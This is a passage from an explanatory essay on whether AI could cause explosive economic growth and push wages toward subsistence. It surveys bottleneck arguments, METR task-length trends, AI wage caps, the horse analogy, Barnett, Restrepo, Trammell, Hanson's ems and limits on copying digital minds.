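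Ord argues that the speed of progress is limited because each improvement takes some time to build and put to use before it can contribute to the next one. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But if each round takes at least a month, at most 12 rounds fit in a year, and a finite number of finite improvements can't produce infinite speed. Ord expects an explosion to settle into fast exponential growth once the rounds can get no shorter, and then to level off. This rules out the infinite result, which hardly anyone believed in, but still allows a very large and rapid rise.

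### Tasks that AI cannot do

Economists' main doubt is whether AI can replace people in enough of the economy. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve." For example, farming once made up about half of US output. Machines made farming so productive, and food so cheap, that its share fell to a couple of percent, so further gains in farming barely affect total output.

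The size of this effect depends on how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. In models of AI and growth, this elasticity is usually between 0.5 and 0.67, which makes tasks complements. If it is 0.5 and AI provides unlimited amounts of the tasks that now account for half of spending, output only doubles, or quadruples if everyone whose work AI took over moves to the remaining tasks. If AI does the same for tasks that account for 90% of spending, output rises at least tenfold, enough for almost nine years of 30% annual growth.

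So a bottleneck limits output, but growth can still be explosive before output reaches that limit if AI takes over most tasks quickly. Davidson gives the example of human carers, who might eventually absorb most spending but are a small part of the economy now. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, agrees that growth can accelerate, but only after automation has removed the vast majority of these "weak links," which delays the large gains.

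How long the delay lasts depends on the pace of automation. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fitted a task-based model to US data and found that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation raises growth by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines, and it accounts for around half of past growth, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the two economists.

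Jones and Tonetti's projections vary widely. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes figures from their paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor, a blogger, expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow for. Past rates of automation are a weak guide here, since the optimists' central claim is that AI will automate tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

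Automation might also lead to more automation. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which each task produces data that improves the machines doing it. If capital is fixed, the share of tasks left to people shrinks ever more slowly. If output can also be invested in more capital, growth explodes in finite time, even though tasks are strong complements. But the model assumes that data can eventually make machines good at any task, which people worried about bottlenecks doubt.

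### Experiments, land and regulation

Benjamin Jones considered 30% growth "very unlikely" in his review of Davidson's report. Davidson had argued that growth has already risen tenfold more than once, from about 0.03% a year in ancient times to 0.3% around 1400 and 3% in the 20th century. Jones replied that this ratio depends on very uncertain ancient figures. He thought we can be sure only that growth rose by about 3 percentage points, which is no precedent for a rise of 27. He also pointed out that 30% growth would raise income per person about 700-fold in 25 years (he rounds this up to 1,000), while American incomes today are only about 100 times the starvation level.

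He doubted that more machines would help with many of the things people want. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them doesn't get anyone across town faster. Faster travel requires a new kind of vehicle and therefore more research, which has its own bottlenecks. For example, if an AI physicist's theories can be tested only with a bigger particle collider, it has to wait for someone to build one.

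Davidson answered that incomes could rise a long way without new kinds of goods. Some people already consume more than $1 million a year, while average world income is about $10,000. Raising everyone to that level would be a hundredfold increase, which takes 18 years at 30% annual growth. The argument works for medical advice, software or teaching, but less well for houses in the best locations or the personal attention of other people, which the rich also buy and AI cannot multiply.

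Land in good locations and some natural resources are fixed factors. The condition for acceleration assumes their share γ is constant, but if machines are poor substitutes for them, γ will rise as machines multiply. It could rise from 0.1 to above 1/3 during the expansion, and growth would then stop accelerating. Energy is less of a constraint at first, because investment can add solar panels and power stations until suitable sites run out.

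Governments may also hold back growth. Jones expects owners of existing businesses and workers with threatened skills to resist, and he notes that most people live in countries that have failed to adopt even existing technology. Davidson replies that one willing country would be enough. A country with 1% of world output that grew by 30% a year, while the rest grew by 3%, would make up half the world economy in 20 years. But other countries would have to keep selling it chips, energy and raw materials.

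### Signs of acceleration so far

AI companies report that AI is already speeding up their research, and the length of the tasks that AI can do is growing faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software and research tasks that the best models complete half the time. In the measurements that Tadepalli cites, that length doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 as a whole, but every 131 days from 2023 on. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so would faster spending on hardware, and by the estimate that Tadepalli uses, more computing power accounts for slightly over half of the growth. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

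The evidence from the wider economy is older and points against acceleration. The economist William Nordhaus proposed seven tests, based on US data on productivity, wages and capital, of whether information technology was about to cause explosive growth. Davidson reports that, as of 2014, five were negative and the other two suggested explosive growth only around 2100. Benjamin Jones adds that economic growth did not accelerate during the digital revolution, although the amount of computation a dollar buys rose by more than 30% a year. A bottleneck could explain this pattern, but so could the usual delay before a new technology is widely used. These observations also predate AI that can do much research, so they cannot rule out a later acceleration. But faster AI research would not complete the loop Davidson described by itself, because total output must also rise faster to pay for more AI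 workers.

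## Whether wages would fall to subsistence for people and digital workers

A digital worker is software that does a person's work and that its owner can copy. Companies could build digital workers like machines, which might speed up growth, but these workers would also compete with people for jobs. In Malthus's model, adding workers to the same land lowered each worker's income. Some writers expect incomes to fall in the same way for people, and then for the digital workers that replace them.

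### The cap on wages

Once an AI can do a job, no employer will pay a person more than the AI costs for the same work. If a machine matches a bookkeeper for 50 cents an hour, bookkeepers can charge at most 50 cents. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, writes the cap as

wage ≤ λ × k × r

Here r is the price of renting a chip for an hour, k is the number of chip-hours needed for an hour of AI work, and λ (lambda) is the number of hours the AI needs to match one hour of a person's work. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, a typical price in 2024, and k and λ are both 1, the cap is $2. Zhu's illustrative figures range from 5 cents, for simple tasks that a small model can do, to $10.

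The cap falls as software improves and rises when new uses for AI push up the price of chips. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, describes a race between the supply of AI labor and the demand for it. He guesses that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any job a person can, would cost well under 10 cents an hour. Recently, though, demand has grown faster than supply. In a 2026 interview with two economists, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since.

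Workers displaced by earlier machines have moved to other work, but AGI would leave them no other work to move to. A low dollar wage could still buy as much as wages do now if AI also lowers prices. If everything becomes 50 times cheaper, 50 cents will buy what $25 buys today. The cap on wages threatens living standards only if wages fall faster than the prices of what people need.

A common reply to this argument is the law of comparative advantage, which says that even if AI is better than people at everything, both sides gain when people do the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest. The economics blogger Noah Smith used the law to argue that people might keep well-paid jobs however good AI gets, though he clarifies in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that this is possible, not certain. The gain from trade can be very small, and the law does not guarantee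 that people could live on it.

### What happened to horses

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* illustrates this with a farmer who owns a horse and a tractor. In a day, the horse can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles, and the tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in plowing, because it gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it plows, while the tractor gives up 10. If the horse plows an acre, the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

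Horses had survived earlier machines. Railways cut the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in 1830 to one in 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Then engines replaced horses in nearly all their jobs. The US horse population had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but this did not prevent the decline, probably because horses also needed shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time.

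Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About the Horses?*, replies that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, better by about the same margin at every task. AI, he argues, might do the work of a thousand programmers but only two economists, and when its advantage is uneven in this way, people and AI can specialize. He adds that people, unlike horses, can use new technology, and that they own the AI and will spend part of the income from it on one another's services.

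The tractor's advantage over the horse in the example is also uneven, yet the horse still loses its job. Tabarrok concedes that people could produce more and still earn less if the price of what they make falls far enough. One commenter argued that his reply also treats the number of AIs as limited. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, and if a better AI runs on 10, an employer can always add another AI instead of hiring the person. Tabarrok's points about tools and ownership are stronger because they distinguish people from horses no matter how many AIs there are.

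### Fixed land and Barnett's forecast

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, applies Malthus's fixed factor to an economy with AGI. In the notation used so far, his production function is

Y = A × L^a × K^b × T^γ

where L is people and AI workers together, K is other capital, T is land, and the exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market the wage is what one more worker adds to output, or a × Y/L.

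Barnett expects wages to fall at first if AI workers multiply faster than factories and roads. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railroad network would be an enormous project. If a is 0.6 and the number of workers rises tenfold while everything else stays the same, wages fall by 60%. Investors would then build more factories, and AI researchers would improve technology, so Barnett thinks wages could well stay level or rise for many years.

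In the long run, he expects technology to run into physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, each doubling of both workers and capital multiplies wages by 2^(−γ), so wages keep falling. In Malthus's model, deaths would eventually halt the decline because fewer workers would share the land. But AI workers that need less energy than people could keep multiplying at wages on which people starve, and their owners could outbid farmers for land.

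Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Fixed land alone is unlikely to do this in 20 years. With γ at 0.1, each doubling of workers and capital lowers wages by only 7%, even if technology does not improve. A fall to a tenth of today's wages would take 33 doublings, or almost 90 years of growth at 30% a year. It would happen faster if machines were poor substitutes for land, because γ would then rise. Otherwise the 20-year forecast depends on AI workers multiplying far faster than factories, and Barnett expects better technology to offset the effect of that on wages for some time.

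### The race between automation and capital

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the economy as many tasks that differ in complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. The tasks are complements, so the ones that still need people become more valuable as machines get better at the rest. But automation also pushes workers into fewer tasks. Wages rise if capital accumulates quickly enough to keep labor scarce, but can collapse before full automation if it does not.

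The outcome then depends on how many very complex tasks there are. If there are always enough left for people, wages can rise forever. If there is a most complex task, machines can eventually do it, and labor becomes worth only as much as the capital that can replace it. When Korinek and Suh simulate full automation in 20 years and in five, output grows up to ten times faster than in their business-as-usual scenario, and wages collapse. In another simulation, wages collapse after a burst of automation but recover once capital has caught up. Scarce minerals or land worsen the outlook for wages, while automating research improves it. Societies could also keep wages growing by reserving enough "nostalgic jobs" for people, such as priest or judge.

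Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches the milder conclusion that under full automation wages would stay positive but stop rising with output. When AI can do all essential work, a person's work is worth the computing power it saves, and computing power is never free. Total output is then proportional to Q + H, where Q is the world's computing power and H is the computing power needed to reproduce everything people do. Labor's share of income is at most H/(Q + H), which falls toward zero as Q grows. Restrepo puts the world's computers at about 10^21 calculations per second and a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. By these figures, the world's computing power would have to grow about 80,000-fold to match the lowest estimate for eight billion brains.

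He also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Suppose 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced as they used to. If their work was worth less in the AI economy than what they could produce in the zone, the move would raise total output. But output in a competitive market is already as large as possible, so their total wages must be at least as high as before. Some workers could still lose while others gain.

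The proof assumes that labor and computing power are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs land, its workers have to outbid AI companies for it, and they may end up poorer. Barnett and Restrepo both accept that the cost of AI caps wages, but they disagree about the effect of scarce land. Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He also notes that wages and land rents together would rise in any case, though people who own no land would not receive the rents.

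Capital can have the same effect as land. The author's comments on *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describe an economy in which investors choose between tools for human workers and robots that work alone. As robots improve, investors buy fewer tools for people. If a third of the income from people working with tools goes to capital, wages fall unless those tools improve at least a third as fast as the robots. If robots improved by 10% a year and tools by 2%, wages would fall.

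### Wages, labor's share and total income

Total wages can rise even if labor's share of income falls. Labor now receives about 60% of income. If that share fell to 5%, total wages would fall by a sixth if output rose tenfold, but would be more than eight times today's level if output rose a hundredfold. Average pay, by contrast, can make people look better off than they are, because it leaves out those without jobs. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) shows that near full automation, total labor income can shrink because fewer people have jobs, even while pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

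Labor's share might not fall if people prefer some things to come from other people. The economist Philip Trammell examines this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose a consumer's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is now the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human performances. Doubling machine-made goods from 5 units to 10 adds only 0.07, while the first unit of human performance adds 0.63. If machines make goods ever more plentiful while the number of performers stays fixed, nearly all spending eventually goes to performers, even though the consumer never valued them very highly.

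Trammell concludes that a taste for human work will probably slow the fall in labor's share but not reverse it, mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy. In his example, an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would run out of uses for horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people began buying cars and smartphones, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. Watching a human perform also takes time, and people give up more by spending it that way as machine-made entertainment improves.

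Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, thinks performers are the wrong example. He told Patel that many ordinary jobs have a personal part, such as a doctor explaining a diagnosis, and customers might pay for a person to keep doing that part after AI takes over the rest. In one of his experiments, people offered much more for a unique art print by a person than for one by an AI. When they learned that there were 500 copies, the human print lost much of its premium. Imas admits that nobody has the data to estimate how much of the economy would benefit from such preferences.

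People can also live on income other than wages. Investments, welfare payments or charity could support people whose work earned almost nothing, so Barnett stresses that he is not predicting mass starvation. People who own shares in AI companies would do well, while those with no savings would depend on governments to tax and redistribute the gains. Imas worries that people living on government checks would be at the mercy of whoever was in power, which is a reason to give them shares instead.

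### Digital workers in *The Age of Em*

Hanson applies the Malthusian argument to digital workers in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. An em is a computer emulation of a particular human brain, with that person's memories and skills. If a law firm needs a thousand more lawyers, it can copy the em of one good lawyer a thousand times. As long as the wage exceeds the cost of an em's hardware, energy and cooling, someone can profit by making another copy. Competition therefore drives wages down to that cost, which is the subsistence wage for an em.

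Cheap copying is enough to push wages down to subsistence, so this argument does not depend on land. Slow population growth and customs such as late marriage kept preindustrial people above bare subsistence, and cheap copying removes both. A company could replace lost ems in hours, and ems who refused to work for low pay would lose their jobs to copies of the few who accepted it. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of the few hundred people best suited to the work.

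He still thinks ems' lives would be worth living. Most people in history lived near subsistence, he argues, and most of them were glad to be alive. Ems would not need to suffer hunger, disease or pain, and they could spend their leisure in luxurious virtual surroundings that cost almost nothing to run. Employers would also choose to copy people who enjoy working hard.

The economist Bryan Caplan answered that buyers would want obedient ems and would select for docility until the workforce resembled slaves. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, objected in his review that the same competition would lead people to edit the minds themselves, as well as choose which ones to copy. Selection also weakens the evidence ems could give about their own welfare, because an employer has reason to copy workers who don't complain, whether or not they are happy. The case that ems would have good lives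 is strongest if they remain similar to the people they were copied from, but competition gives their owners a reason to change them.

### Competition between minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a darker version of this argument in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. In one of his scenarios, uploaded minds (his term for ems) replace parts of themselves with more efficient standard modules. Each replacement is profitable, but eventually no conscious being may be left. In another, minds that spend time on humor, art, friendship or play lose out to minds that only work and copy themselves. Evolution has favored these activities in people partly because they advertise good genes or skills, but digital minds might find ways to prove their abilities that use fewer resources.

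In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the same danger in a "multipolar" scenario, where many AI systems or their owners compete and none is in control. The economy could become enormously productive without containing anyone who benefits, which he compares to "a Disneyland without children." Competition would preserve consciousness and enjoyment if high intelligence required them, but nobody knows whether it does. Bostrom argues that market competition would not preserve them if they made minds less productive.

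A milder form of selection may already operate on the owners of wealth. Trammell argued in the interview with Patel that people who never tire of accumulating capital save more than others, so they could end up owning most of it. Until now, death has limited this concentration, because their heirs or foundations spent the money. Long-lived people, or AI systems that own property, might never spend theirs.

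Alexander generalized the idea in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, using the Malthusian trap as one of his main examples. Rats on an island with plenty of food can make art until their population catches up with the food supply. After that, the rats that give up art to gather more food outbreed the rest. He uses this as a metaphor for any competition in which people must sacrifice their other values to keep up, even if it has nothing to do with population.

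Hanson thinks a return to subsistence is likely even without ems. His 2009 blog post *This Is the Dream Time* treats the present as a brief exception during which income has grown faster than population. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would rise by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, and our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms, so income per person must eventually stop growing. Most people now have small families, but Hanson argues that groups with large ones, such as the Hutterites, would come to dominate over many generations. Income would fall back to subsistence only if the descendants of such groups kept having large families, and many of their children might leave and adopt the habits of everyone else. Ems are less likely to change in this way, since a copy starts with the same preferences as the original.

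### Limits on copying

Hanson assumes that no strong central authority controls reproduction when he predicts the future of humanity's descendants, and that nobody restricts copying when he predicts the future of ems. Carl Shulman and Bostrom consider such restrictions in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) and *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022). They argue that societies with digital citizens could not combine unlimited copying with some of the rights people now take for granted. If a million digital citizens doubled in number every month, there would be about four billion after a year. Guaranteeing each of them an income would exhaust any budget, and giving each of them a vote would let whoever copied fastest win elections.

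They suggest that anyone who creates a digital mind should first set aside enough money to support it. This would raise the cost of adding a worker, and so raise the income at which the population stops growing, much as late marriage did in preindustrial England. A state could also limit the creation of new voters or drop the rule of one vote per mind, for example by making copies share the original's vote. Similarly, it could pay a fixed transfer to each family of copies instead of to each copy.

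Any such limit would put the country that imposed it at a disadvantage, because companies would move to countries that allowed free copying, which would have cheaper workers and larger economies. Similarly, Trammell told Patel that he expects rules reserving political and professional roles for people to be temporary, because more efficient systems would outcompete the countries that kept them. Bostrom's answer in 2004 was a "singleton," a single authority at the top of the world order that could stop such competition. A sufficiently strong treaty could fill this role without a world government, but a bad singleton would be very hard to remove.

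Even with a treaty, inspectors would struggle to find illegal copies, because a copy is just a file until someone runs it. They could monitor the hardware more easily, since running millions of digital workers takes large data centers with specialized chips and a lot of electricity. But each improvement in efficiency would let an owner run more copies on the same chips, so a limit on hardware would have to keep tightening to hold the number of workers constant.
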